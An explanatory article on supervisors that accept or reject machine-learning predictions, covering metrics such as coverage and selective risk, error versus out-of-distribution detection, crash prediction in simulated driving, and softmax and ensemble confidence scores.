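# Supervising machine-learning predictions: how to measure and compare models that can withhold an answer

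## What a supervisor does and what a perfect one would achieve

A machine-learning model makes a prediction from an input, such as the name of a road sign from a photograph or a diagnosis from a medical scan. Most models return a prediction for every input, even one that is very unlike their training examples. A supervisor is a second component that accepts or rejects each prediction before the rest of the system can use it. When it rejects one, the system switches to a fallback, a safer course of action that does not depend on the prediction.

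Engineers add supervisors because they cannot eliminate a model's errors. *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022) describes the contract between a neural network (a model that learns from examples) and the surrounding software as probabilistic, meaning that errors may be rare but the software must expect some. It mentions a self-driving car that crashed after failing to recognise an overturned truck. *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring* (Weiss and Tonella, 2021) explains that the training data probably contained too few overturned trucks. In such a case, a network without a supervisor returns a prediction with nothing to distinguish it from a reliable one.

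### From input to fallback

Suppose a hospital uses a program to help read scans. For each scan, the model computes a prediction, such as "healthy". The software also computes a confidence score, a single number that should be higher when the prediction is more likely to be right. The supervisor compares this score with a threshold the engineers set beforehand. If the score reaches the threshold, the prediction goes into the patient's record. Otherwise, the system discards it and sends the scan to a doctor.

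The score does not have to be a probability. Only how it ranks predictions matters, because any rescaling that preserves the ranking leaves every decision unchanged, as long as the threshold is rescaled the same way. Software engineers often use the opposite quantity, uncertainty, and accept a prediction when its uncertainty is below the threshold.

Fallbacks vary much more than scores do. A self-driving car can switch on its warning lights and slow to a stop, and a customer-service program can ask the user for more information and try again. Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* that a railway system can treat repeated rejections as a reason to enter a safe state and stop the component, while an aircraft can't do this and must keep going. A component that recognises traffic signs can tolerate an occasional rejection if a correct recognition follows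 early enough for the car to brake. The consequences of a rejection therefore depend on the system around the model.

Designs also differ in where the rejection happens. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey of the field, distinguish three architectures:

- A separated rejector filters inputs before they reach the model. Engineers can attach it to any model, and it saves the computation on rejected inputs, but it has no access to the model's output and so serves mostly to catch inputs unlike the training data.
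- A dependent rejector runs after the model and uses what the model computed, usually through a confidence score. The scan reader above works this way.
- An integrated rejector is part of the model, which learns "reject" as one more possible output. Training both parts together can improve both, though it usually takes a purpose-built learning algorithm.

### Four outcomes

A prediction is right or wrong, and the supervisor accepts or rejects it, so each input has four possible outcomes. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 test inputs right, and its supervisor rejects 150 of the predictions, 70 of them wrong and 80 right.

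| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 820 | 30 | 850 |
| Rejected | 80 | 70 | 150 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Two of these cells count the supervisor's mistakes. The 30 accepted errors are missed errors, or silent failures, because the rest of the system uses them without any warning. The 80 rejected correct answers are false alarms. All the basic measures come from the same four counts, but software engineering and machine learning use different names for the measures.

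| Measure | Calculation | Value | Other names in the literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | accepted ÷ all inputs | 850/1,000 = 85% | coverage; one minus the rejection rate |
| Supervised accuracy | right and accepted ÷ accepted | 820/850 = 96.5% | selective accuracy; nonrejected accuracy |
| Selective risk | wrong and accepted ÷ accepted | 30/850 = 3.5% | selective error rate |
| Missed errors | wrong and accepted ÷ all inputs | 30/1,000 = 3% | residual misclassification probability |
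| False alarms | right and rejected ÷ right | 80/900 = 8.9% | false positive rate |

Most of the confusion between papers comes from the denominators. The same 30 missed errors are 3% of all inputs, 3.5% of accepted inputs and 30% of the model's errors. Multiplying selective risk by the acceptance rate gives missed errors as a share of all inputs, which here is 3.5% of 85%, or about 3%. The "false negative rate" in a paper is the share of the model's errors that were missed, here 30%. Weiss and Tonella treat an error as the "positive" case because the supervisor has to detect errors, so a missed error is a false negative and a false alarm is a false positive. A reader who thinks of a right answer as positive would expect the reverse.

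"Accuracy" also has more than one meaning. Khokhar and colleagues use the word for the share of all inputs whose prediction is both right and accepted, which is 82% in the example. By that measure the supervisor lowered accuracy from 90% to 82%, even though supervised accuracy rose from 90% to 96.5%. Both figures are correct. The supervisor only withheld 150 predictions, without correcting any, and the ones it withheld were less accurate than average.

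A supervisor that rejected 150 inputs at random would catch 15 errors on average and leave supervised accuracy at 90%. The supervisor in the example caught 70 errors, but more than half of the predictions it rejected were correct. This is fairly common when errors are a small minority of the inputs.

### Where the two vocabularies come from

The idea is almost as old as automatic pattern recognition. *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (Chow, 1957) treated character recognition as a statistical decision in which rejection was one of the options. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described an optimal rejection rule, now known as Chow's rule, and the general relation between errors and rejections under it. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) took up the name "selective classification"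 for the same thing and gave machine learning its vocabulary of risk and coverage. Software engineers came to the problem from fault tolerance, where wrapping an unreliable component in a monitor is standard practice. In that tradition, Weiss and Tonella proposed supervised metrics in 2021. These apply the model's usual performance measure to accepted inputs only, and the result is reported together with the acceptance rate or combined with it into one number, the S-score. Rejected inputs are left out because the system never uses the model's outputs for them.

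### Two useless supervisors

A supervisor that rejects all 1,000 inputs misses no errors. El-Yaniv and Wiener note that zero risk is trivial to achieve this way, and Khokhar and colleagues remark that such a decision-maker is never wrong but also not useful. Its supervised accuracy is zero divided by zero, so papers assign it a value by convention. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) sets it to 0, whereas El-Yaniv and Wiener's "zero risk" amounts to setting it to 100%.

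The opposite extreme is a supervisor that accepts everything. Its acceptance rate is 100%, and it has no false alarms and 100 missed errors. Its supervised accuracy is 90%, the same as the model's accuracy without a supervisor.

Nobody would deploy either extreme, but they show how easily a single number can mislead, and the same problem occurs between them. *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (2015) demonstrates this for supervised accuracy by comparing a rejector that removes exactly the errors with one that also removes some correct answers. Both score 100%. In the running example, the first would accept 900 inputs, while the second might accept 500, or only 5.

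The acceptance rate alone is also a poor measure of a supervisor, because it doesn't depend on which inputs are rejected. Suppose two supervisors each accept 900 of the 1,000 inputs. One rejects the 100 errors, so its supervised accuracy is 100%. The other rejects 100 correct predictions, which leaves 800 correct out of 900, or 88.9%, lower than the 90% accuracy without a supervisor.

Real systems trade coverage against supervised accuracy. In the 2021 experiments by Weiss and Tonella, a network that classified photographs of European traffic signs was right on 81% of the test set. With the network's highest output score as the confidence score, a lenient threshold accepted 89% of the images and gave a supervised accuracy of 90%. A stricter threshold accepted 75% and gave 97%. Which threshold is better depends on what happens to the rejected images, which neither coverage nor supervised accuracy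 measures. A common approach is to set a limit on one measure in advance and optimize the other. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes both versions, capping selective risk and maximizing coverage, or setting a minimum coverage and minimizing selective risk.

### All and only the errors

In the example, a perfect supervisor rejects the 100 errors and accepts the other 900 inputs, so it misses no errors, raises no false alarms and has a supervised accuracy of 100%. Khokhar and colleagues describe the ideal as rejecting "all and only" the misclassifications. Both conditions are necessary, because a supervisor can reject all the misclassifications by rejecting every input, and it can meet the "only" condition by rejecting nothing.

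Even a perfect supervisor has a ceiling, and the model sets it. Suppose the confidence score places every right prediction above every wrong one, and let *a* be the model's accuracy without supervision and *c* the acceptance rate. Rabanser and Papernot give the best supervised accuracy then attainable:

- 100%, as long as *c* is no greater than *a*;
- *a* ÷ *c*, once *c* exceeds *a*.

With *a* = 90%, a system that accepts 95% of 1,000 inputs must accept at least 50 errors, so its accuracy on accepted inputs can be at most 900/950, or 94.7%. At the example's acceptance rate of 85%, the maximum is 100%. The actual supervisor reached 96.5%, a shortfall of 3.5 percentage points, which Rabanser and Papernot call the selective classification gap.

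A real supervisor can be expected to fall short of a perfect one, because a perfect one would need to have the true answer. Hendrickx and colleagues define a perfect rejector as one that measures the distance between the model's prediction and the true answer, and rejects the prediction whenever that distance exceeds a tolerance. For classification, the tolerance is normally zero. For a numerical prediction, such as a steering angle, someone has to decide how large an error is tolerable. Where there are only two possible answers, a system with a perfect supervisor could take the opposite of every rejected prediction and never be wrong, so it would not need a fallback and would amount to a perfect model.

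Practical supervisors estimate the chance of an error from whatever signals they have, and two different kinds of uncertainty get in the way.

Aleatoric uncertainty lies in what the model has to predict. Weiss and Tonella illustrate it with a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 4, where only the writer knows which. If 100 such images are equally ambiguous and half were meant as a 1, a model that always answers "1" is right on 50. Nothing in the images separates the correct answers from the errors, so no confidence score computed from the images can separate them either. The supervisor can reject the whole group and raise 50 false alarms, or accept it and miss 50 errors. More training data will not help, but a better input might, such as one that also shows the digits on either side.

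Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model, because it was trained on too little data or its architecture or training settings were poorly chosen. Weiss and Tonella give the examples of a digit on a slightly altered background and a 4 in Roman numerals. A person reads both at once, but a network may get them wrong if its training set contained nothing similar. In theory, good enough data and an optimal configuration would remove this uncertainty, but there are far too many possible inputs to cover in practice. For example, it is impractical to collect road images in every combination of weather and light.

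Epistemic errors should be easier for a supervisor to catch, because the input does contain the answer. But the confidence score often comes from the same network, with the same gaps in its training. Khokhar and colleagues cite earlier work on a broad family of networks that almost always give high confidence scores to inputs far from the training data, so a threshold on that score would tend to accept the predictions it should reject.

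The reject-option literature divides the problem slightly differently. Hendrickx and colleagues speak of novelty rejection when the input is unlike anything in the training set, and of ambiguity rejection when the model cannot recover the right relation between input and answer. Ambiguity rejection covers truly ambiguous inputs, but it also covers cases where the model is too simple for its task, which would be epistemic under Weiss and Tonella's definition.

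El-Yaniv and Wiener studied whether the ideal is achievable when nothing is ambiguous. They assume that some rule available to the learner labels every input correctly, and they require a guarantee of zero errors on accepted inputs. Their strategy keeps every rule that fits all the training examples and accepts a new input only if all those rules agree on its label. The correct rule is always among those kept, so an accepted prediction cannot be wrong. If the number of candidate rules is finite, the share of inputs rejected shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of training examples.

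That is better than one might expect, but it is only half of the ideal, because the strategy also rejects inputs on which its chosen rule is right if another surviving rule disagrees. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that no strategy with the same guarantee can accept more. With infinitely many candidate rules, a learner that guarantees zero errors may have to reject every input. They construct a distribution of inputs on which this happens for linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight line or its higher-dimensional equivalent.

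Outside such idealised settings, Rabanser and Papernot bound the gap by a sum of five terms: noise in the answers themselves, a model too weak to learn the best available rule, a confidence score that ranks predictions in the wrong order, chance variation in a finite test set, and a remainder for imperfect training and for data that change after deployment. A new confidence score may not close a gap of 3.5 points, because only the ranking term is directly due to the score. If the errors come from images that could be a 1 or a 4, even the best score will leave them mixed in with right answers.

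## Deciding what the supervisor should block

The counts in the previous section assume that a supervisor should block wrong predictions. Many published evaluations use a different target, and a supervisor that does very well on one target can do badly on another. Researchers use three:

- Wrong predictions. Whether a prediction is wrong depends on the model and on the true answer.
- Unfamiliar inputs, which are inputs unlike the training data. The literature calls them out-of-distribution. Whether an input is unfamiliar has nothing to do with the model's answer.
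- Predictions that make the whole system fail. This depends on everything around the model, including the other software, the machine it controls and what happens next.

Suppose a car reads traffic signs. It might correctly read a stop sign half covered in snow, even though the input is unfamiliar, or misread an ordinary stop sign. It might also misread a stop sign in one video frame, read it correctly in the next twenty, and still stop in time.

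### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

Engineers look for unfamiliar inputs because a running system has no access to the true answer but can always compare an input with the training data. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that detecting unfamiliar inputs is only a proxy for finding errors. It assumes that a network is right on inputs like its training data and wrong on all others.

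They compare two ideal supervisors. Let *f*(*x*) be the model's prediction for an input *x*, and Ω(*x*) the true answer. The ideal error detector rejects *x* whenever *f*(*x*) ≠ Ω(*x*). The ideal detector of unfamiliar inputs rejects *x* whenever *x* comes from a different distribution than the training data. The second rule does not depend on *f*, so it rejects the same inputs whether the model is good or bad.

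The accuracy figures in the same paper show how much the two can differ. A network classified images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, trucks and ships. It was right on 93.7% of the original test images, but its accuracy fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% on copies brightened to three increasing levels. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 original images and 1,000 copies at the middle level, and a detector separates the two groups perfectly.

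| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, all accepted | 937 | 63 | 1,000 |
| Brightened images, all rejected | 552 | 448 | 1,000 |
| Total | 1,489 | 511 | 2,000 |

This component scores 100% as a detector of unfamiliar inputs, but as a supervisor it raises 552 false alarms and misses 63 errors. Its supervised accuracy is 93.7%, which is the model's accuracy on ordinary images. A better model would lead to more false alarms, because if a new network got 900 of the brightened images right, the same detector would block all 900.

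It is also unclear where "unfamiliar" begins. At the lowest level of brightening the network was still right on four images in five. Researchers settle the matter by convention, treating the standard test images as familiar and some other set as unfamiliar. Guérin and colleagues sort the other sets into three kinds:

- Novelty: the true answer is not one of the model's classes, as when a classifier of cats and dogs receives a picture of a frog.
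- Covariate shift: the conditions have changed but the input still has a valid answer, as with the brightened images.
- Adversarial attack: someone has altered the input, usually imperceptibly, to make the model fail.

A supervisor that rejects all unfamiliar inputs, and only those, raises no false alarms because the model cannot be right about them. It would still accept the model's 63 errors on familiar images.

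To see how much this matters in practice, they paired each of three image collections with nine unfamiliar sets, three of each kind. They ran two network architectures on all 27 pairings, which gave 54 scenarios, and tested six supervisors. They conclude that very good results on unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety, and that ranking supervisors by those results does not identify the best one at catching errors. They also found that supervisors improved when fitted only to the training examples the model got right. Otherwise the supervisor learns to accept inputs that resemble known errors.

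All of this concerns image classifiers, but the argument applies to other models too. Anyone with labelled test data can run the model, see which predictions are wrong and count how many of those the supervisor rejects, so there is little reason to measure a proxy such as how well it detects unfamiliar inputs. Detecting unfamiliar inputs still makes sense when labels are missing or the inputs have no right answer.

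### A test framework built on unfamiliar inputs

*Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2019) proposes a common test for supervisors, because researchers were evaluating each one on its own scenario with its own metric. The framework combines four datasets, six test cases and seven metrics. In every test case, the supervisor has to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

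| Familiar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs | Test counts | Unfamiliar share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Handwritten characters from over 50 alphabets | 10,000 / 10,000 | 50% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Tiny ImageNet photographs, 200 classes | 10,000 / 10,000 | 50% |
| Simulated motorway in sun | The same motorway in fog | 788 / 787 | 50% |
| Simulated motorway in sun | Simulated city streets | 788 / 488 | 38% |
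| Real driving, dry daylight | Real driving at night | 127,500 / 75,000 | 37% |
| Real driving, dry daylight | Real driving in rain | 127,500 / 60,000 | 32% |

Only one of the seven metrics depends on whether the model's predictions are right. It is the acceptance rate at which accuracy on the mixed test set returns to the model's accuracy on familiar inputs alone. Five of the others measure how well the supervisor's score separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, and the last is the acceptance rate at which the supervisor blocks every unfamiliar input.

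Henriksson and colleagues ran three of the six cases. For the photographs, they used a network with 91.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and took its highest output score as the confidence score. Given a random familiar image and a random unfamiliar one, the supervisor assigned lower confidence to the unfamiliar one about 86% of the time. But to get back to 91.9% accuracy on the mixed set, it could accept only 22.6% of inputs. No threshold rejected every unfamiliar image without also rejecting every familiar one.

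The supervisor in the two motorway cases was a variational autoencoder, a network that learns what its training images look like and gives a low likelihood to images that differ. It separated sun from fog and motorway from city perfectly. But it was not paired with a driving or recognition model, so nobody could tell how many errors it would have prevented. If a vision system already copes well with fog, this supervisor would only add false alarms.

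The framework also counts every accepted unfamiliar input as an error. That is reasonable for a letter shown to a digit reader, but less so for Tiny ImageNet, which includes some of the same kinds of animals and vehicles as CIFAR-10. If the network correctly labels a Tiny ImageNet cat and the supervisor accepts the answer, the framework still counts it as a missed error.

### From wrong predictions to crashes

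Even a supervisor that detects every wrong prediction may not prevent every system failure. Weiss and Tonella point out that researchers mostly evaluate supervisors on the model's predictions, although a supervisor's purpose is to prevent system failures. For a program that labels images, a wrong prediction is a system failure. In many other applications, wrong predictions and system failures are only correlated, and a software bug or hardware fault can bring the system down even when every prediction is right.

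Driving shows the difference. In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019) studied networks that turn a camera image into a steering angle. They note that the best angle for a new situation is generally unknown, and that even if it were known, it would be hard to say in advance how large a deviation counts as an error. Two cars can both drive well through the same bend at different angles and speeds.

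A single error also matters less than a sequence of them. The simulator in their study produced about ten images a second, so the next prediction could correct a bad steering value after a tenth of a second. A small error that persists is more dangerous, even if no single prediction would look alarming. A car travelling at 30 miles an hour and heading one degree off course drifts sideways about 23 centimetres a second, or more than a metre in five seconds.

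Stocco and colleagues therefore define a misbehaviour by its outcome: the system violates one of its requirements because of the network's outputs. They looked at two kinds, collisions and driving off the road. Their supervisor, SelfOracle, works in three steps:

1. An autoencoder, trained on images from normal driving, tries to reconstruct each camera image. Its reconstruction error is larger when the image is unlike the training images.
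2. A filter averages the error over several recent images, so that one odd frame does not set off an alarm.
3. SelfOracle raises an alarm when the averaged error exceeds a threshold, which they set by choosing how often they would tolerate a false alarm in normal driving.

They ran three driving networks on three tracks under eight conditions, 72 simulations in all. One condition was the same as in training. The others added a day-night cycle, rain, snow or fog, or combined the day-night cycle with one kind of weather. To count as a successful prediction, an alarm had to come in a window of about three seconds that ended more than four seconds before the crash. These are the results for the variational autoencoder, one of the two best versions at these thresholds:

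| False-alarm rate aimed for | Misbehaviours predicted | False alarms in changed conditions | False alarms in normal conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 405 of 526 (77%) | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| 1% | 294 of 526 (56%) | 5.2% | 0.2% |

DeepRoad, an earlier method for checking inputs, predicted 33% of the misbehaviours at a false-alarm rate of 9.7% in changed conditions. These figures come from a reimplementation, because the original code was not available. In the paper's introduction, the 77% appears with a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal driving, but in the detailed results the corresponding rate is 4.6%.

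At the looser threshold, SelfOracle raised 405 correct alarms and 1,027 false ones, so only 28% of its alarms preceded a crash. Many of the false alarms arose because SelfOracle measures how unfamiliar a scene is but was tested on predicting crashes, and the cars often drove through unfamiliar rain and fog without crashing.

Predictions stayed almost as good up to six seconds ahead, but Stocco and colleagues warn that this may be partly because conditions on the tracks worsened gradually and gave early signs of trouble. They also worked from recorded images and assumed that an alarm would start a recovery manoeuvre, so the 77% is the share of crashes predicted in time, and nobody knows how many of those the car would have avoided. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) addresses the same prediction problem using uncertainty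 scores.

Using both levels makes sense for most teams. Errors on labelled data are plentiful and easy to count, so they are useful for choosing between scores. The final test should measure system failures with the fallback switched on.

### When right and wrong are hard to separate

Counting errors requires a rule for what an error is. For numerical predictions, ambiguous inputs and mislabelled test data, the choice of rule can change the assessment of a supervisor.

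#### Numerical predictions

When a model predicts a number, a task called regression, judging whether a prediction is acceptable requires a tolerance, the largest error that still counts as correct. Suppose a model predicts steering angles for 1,000 images whose correct angles are known. It is within 1 degree on 800 of them, between 1 and 3 degrees off on 150, and more than 3 degrees off on 50. A supervisor rejects 100 predictions, including all 50 that are more than 3 degrees off and 50 from the middle group.

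| Tolerance | Errors | Errors caught | Missed errors | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 degrees | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 1 degree | 200 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

With a tolerance of 3 degrees, the supervisor catches every error but also rejects some good predictions. With a tolerance of 1 degree, it rejects no good predictions but misses half of the errors. The supervisor made the same decisions in both cases. An evaluation should therefore justify its tolerance by how much error the system can withstand, and preferably report results for more than one tolerance.

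A tolerance is optional. Weiss and Tonella define uncertainty for regression as a number that rises with the severity of the deviation, and an evaluation can likewise report the average deviation among accepted predictions. It should also report the largest deviations, because an average can hide one enormous error among many tiny ones.

#### Ambiguous inputs

Some inputs have more than one defensible label, such as a digit that could be a 1 or a 4. If the test set stores only one of those labels, a model that gives the other is marked wrong. The evaluator can instead count either label as right or require the supervisor to reject the input, depending on how the model will be used. For a digit on a cheque, accepting either label would be a mistake, because the writer meant one particular amount.

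In *CHASE*, Jhawar, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained a supervisor to reject ambiguous cases. The task was to tell from video whether two vesicles, cell-sized bubbles of fat molecules, are still joined by a microscopic neck. Each pair is either joined or not, but the neck may be too faint to see or hidden by the viewing angle. The ambiguity comes from missing evidence, which is a little different from a digit that can reasonably be read two ways.

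CHASE contains two predictors, one that has learned how joined vesicles move and one that has learned how separate vesicles move. Each predicts the next video frame. If one does much better, the evidence favours its explanation, and if they do about equally well, the case is ambiguous. Another component decides whether to accept the answer. Its training target was a penalty for accepting each case: 1 if the answer was wrong, 0.62 if it was right but the case was ambiguous, and 0 otherwise. The ambiguity labels came from a simulator in which the researchers could set how much evidence to hide.

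They tested it on ten simulated datasets and compared it with other methods, including a deep ensemble, which combines several separately trained networks. It and the deep ensemble both accepted about 80% of cases.

| | Deep ensemble | CHASE |
|---|---|---|
| Selective risk | 3.82% | 4.25% |
| Share of rejections that were ambiguous cases | 35% | 48% |
| Cases handled as intended | 66.6% | 71.2% |

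The last row counts an ambiguous case as handled well only if the supervisor rejects it, and a clear case only if it accepts a right answer. The deep ensemble has slightly lower selective risk, though the difference is smaller than the typical variation between datasets. CHASE does better on the other two measures. When Jhawar and colleagues trained the same component on errors alone, or on shuffled ambiguity labels, selective risk fell by about half a percentage point, but the share of rejections that were ambiguous fell by 11 to 13 points.

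Part of the benefit came without increasing errors. A simple threshold on the gap between the two predictors, which used no ambiguity labels, gave a selective risk of 3.80%, and 39% of the cases it rejected were ambiguous.

It is less clear that these cases should be rejected at all. When forced to answer, the deep ensemble was right on 88% of the ambiguous sequences, compared with 90.5% of all sequences. If only errors matter, a supervisor that rejected all the ambiguous sequences would raise about seven false alarms for every error it caught. The ambiguity target suits a scientist who wants only conclusions that the video supports, while an error target is better for someone who just needs the answer to be right most of the time. The real vesicle cases are too few to help decide, since there were only 11 and just one was a separated pair. CHASE accepted eight, all of which the model had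 classified correctly, and rejected the separated pair, which the model had misclassified.

#### Mislabelled test data

Wrong labels in the test set distort results most when a supervisor is good. In the running example from the previous section, the supervisor accepted 850 predictions, of which 30 were errors, a selective risk of 3.5%. Suppose that in 10 of those 30 cases the model was right and the label was wrong. Those 10 labels, among 1,000 inputs, would account for a third of the recorded missed errors, and the true selective risk would be 20 out of 850, or 2.4%.

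Because missed errors are few, people can check all of them by hand. But if they check nothing else, their corrections can only lower the number of missed errors, which favours the supervisor. The test may also have marked a wrong prediction as right because the model repeated a labelling mistake. A fair check therefore also covers a random sample of the accepted predictions that the test marked as right, and ideally the people checking cannot see the model's answer.

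### The mix of familiar and unfamiliar inputs

When a test set contains both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, their proportions can decide which supervisor scores better. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 familiar inputs right and every unfamiliar input wrong, because the unfamiliar inputs belong to classes the model doesn't have. Supervisor A catches most errors on familiar inputs, accepting 820 right predictions and 30 of the 100 wrong ones, but it accepts 40% of unfamiliar inputs. Supervisor B accepts 820 right predictions and 70 wrong ones on familiar inputs, but only 5% of unfamiliar inputs.

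| Test set | Supervisor | Familiar errors missed | Unfamiliar inputs accepted | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 familiar, 20 unfamiliar | A | 30 | 8 | 38/858 = 4.4% |
| 1,000 familiar, 20 unfamiliar | B | 70 | 1 | 71/891 = 8.0% |
| 1,000 familiar, 1,000 unfamiliar | A | 30 | 400 | 430/1,250 = 34.4% |
| 1,000 familiar, 1,000 unfamiliar | B | 70 | 50 | 120/940 = 12.8% |

A is clearly better on the first test set and much worse on the second, although neither supervisor has changed. The general relation is simple. Let *p* be the share of unfamiliar inputs, *m*<sub>F</sub> the share of familiar inputs that end as missed errors, and *m*<sub>U</sub> the same share for unfamiliar inputs. Then

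missed errors as a share of all inputs = (1 − *p*) × *m*<sub>F</sub> + *p* × *m*<sub>U</sub>.

For A the two rates are 3% and 40%, and for B they are 7% and 5%. A is better when *p* is below about 10%, and B is better when it is above that. Test sets are often split equally between familiar and unfamiliar inputs because this is convenient. B scores better on such a test set, but A is better for a system in which one input in fifty is unfamiliar.

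The mix of familiar and unfamiliar inputs also affects metrics that seem to describe the supervisor alone. In the 2019 framework of Henriksson and colleagues, the highest acceptance rate with no unfamiliar input accepted was 0.50 for fog and 0.62 for city streets. Separation was perfect in both tests, and the two values are just the shares of familiar images in the test sets, 788 of 1,575 and 788 of 1,276. City streets seem to have been harder to detect than fog despite their higher value, since their scores were closer to those of the familiar images.

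The kind of unfamiliar inputs in the test matters as much as the number. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, tested three supervisors on four networks trained on CIFAR-10, using 10,000 familiar and 10,000 unfamiliar images each time. They set the threshold so that the supervisor rejected 95% of the unfamiliar images, then measured how many familiar images it also rejected. One supervisor, paired with one of the networks, rejected 0.5% of the familiar images when the unfamiliar ones were random noise and 42% when they were photographs of house numbers. One might expect noise to be the easiest test, but with another network the same supervisor rated the noise images as more normal than the real photographs about 94% of the time.

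Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, argue for testing on familiar and unfamiliar inputs together. They compared a network given standard training with a version trained on images that combined pieces of different photographs. The second version was better at detecting unfamiliar images but worse at ranking its own errors on familiar ones. Their joint measures, which use separate scores for unfamiliarity and for likely errors, favoured the standard version. In their tests, the separate unfamiliarity score helped a good deal when the unfamiliar inputs were very different from the training data, but only slightly when they were similar.

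Li and colleagues calculate the acceptance rate on familiar inputs only, so it does not fall just because the test contains more unfamiliar ones. Selective risk still depends on the share of unfamiliar inputs, because every one the supervisor accepts counts as an error.

The best source for the mix is a record of what the system meets in use. People can label a random sample of logged inputs and estimate how many are unfamiliar and of what kind. Before deployment there may be no such record, and the honest course is to report results over a range of plausible shares. Any report should include:

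- the number of familiar inputs and of each kind of unfamiliar input;
- the results for each group separately, including acceptance rates and missed errors;
- whether predictions on unfamiliar inputs count as wrong automatically or only when they really are;
- the combined result at the expected mix, and the share at which the ranking of the supervisors changes.

With the separate results, readers can work out the combined figure for their own system and check the arithmetic. In the 2022 experiments, one supervisor supposedly accepted 56.96% of a set of 10,000 photographs and 10,000 noise images, with an error rate of 10%. About 10,253 of the 11,392 accepted inputs would then have to be right. Only the 10,000 photographs can have a right answer, so the published figure must come from some other way of counting.

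## Choosing the confidence score

After deciding to target wrong predictions, engineers choose a confidence score. They can compute it from a single output of the model, from several predictions on the same input, or from something other than the output. These options require very different amounts of computation and often differ in which predictions they would reject first.

### Scores from one prediction

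A network that chooses among classes first computes a raw number for each class. A function called softmax then turns the raw numbers into positive values that add up to 1, by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing by the total. The class with the highest value becomes the prediction. Weiss and Tonella describe three scores that use these values:

- The highest softmax value.
- The gap between the two highest values.
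- The entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, which measures how widely the values are spread. It is 0 when one class has all the weight, and with three classes it can't exceed 1.10. Low entropy means high confidence.

Suppose a network sorts traffic signs into "stop", "yield" and "speed limit". It outputs (0.60, 0.39, 0.01) for image A and (0.55, 0.23, 0.22) for image B, so it predicts "stop" both times. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) uses these values to show that two confidence scores can rank the same predictions in opposite order. Image A has the higher top value (0.60 against 0.55) and the lower entropy (0.72 against 1.00), but image B has the larger gap between its top two values (0.32 against 0.21). If the supervisor can accept only one of the predictions, which one it accepts depends on the score. This can't happen with two classes, because all three scores then depend only on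 the higher value.

These scores require almost no extra computation, since the network computes the softmax values anyway. Weiss and Tonella mention the common criticisms that the scores have little theoretical basis, can severely overstate confidence, and don't work directly for numerical predictions.

### Scores from several predictions

Another approach is to make the prediction several times with slightly different networks and see how much the answers vary. There are three common ways to do this:

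- Dropout sets a random selection of a network's internal values to zero. Engineers normally use it only in training, to stop the network from fitting its examples too closely. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on afterwards and runs each input many times.
- A deep ensemble consists of several networks that engineers train separately from different random starting points.
- A Flipout network has a probability distribution for each weight, where an ordinary network has a fixed number, and draws new weights for each run.

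Suppose five runs on image A give these values:

| Run | Stop | Yield | Speed limit | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.01 | Stop |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.01 | Stop |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.01 | Yield |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 | Stop |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.01 | Yield |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | Stop |

The overall prediction is "stop", and there are four usual ways to score it. Mean softmax is the average value for "stop", 0.60. Vote disagreement, or the variation ratio, is the share of runs that favour another class, here two out of five. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the averages, 0.720. Mutual information is the predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the separate runs, or 0.720 − 0.655 = 0.065.

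Now suppose that all five runs on image B give the same values, (0.55, 0.23, 0.22).

| Score | Image A | Image B | More confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax, or mean softmax | 0.60 | 0.55 | A |
| Gap between the top two | 0.21 | 0.32 | B |
| Entropy, or predictive entropy | 0.72 | 1.00 | A |
| Vote disagreement | 40% | 0% | B |
| Mutual information | 0.065 | 0 | B |

Mean softmax and predictive entropy depend only on the averages, so they don't reflect the conflict between the runs on image A. Vote disagreement and mutual information do, but they assign image B zero uncertainty, even though every run gave "stop" a probability of only 55%.

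For numerical predictions, the usual score is the variance of the answers. Each network in an ensemble can also have a second output that estimates its own variance, and the supervisor averages these estimates.

### Scores from outside the output layer

SelfOracle, from the previous section, scores an image by how badly an autoencoder reconstructs it. Some autoencoders can also help the classifier directly. Khokhar and colleagues point out that the reconstruction may be a cleaner version of a noisy image, which the classifier can use as its input.

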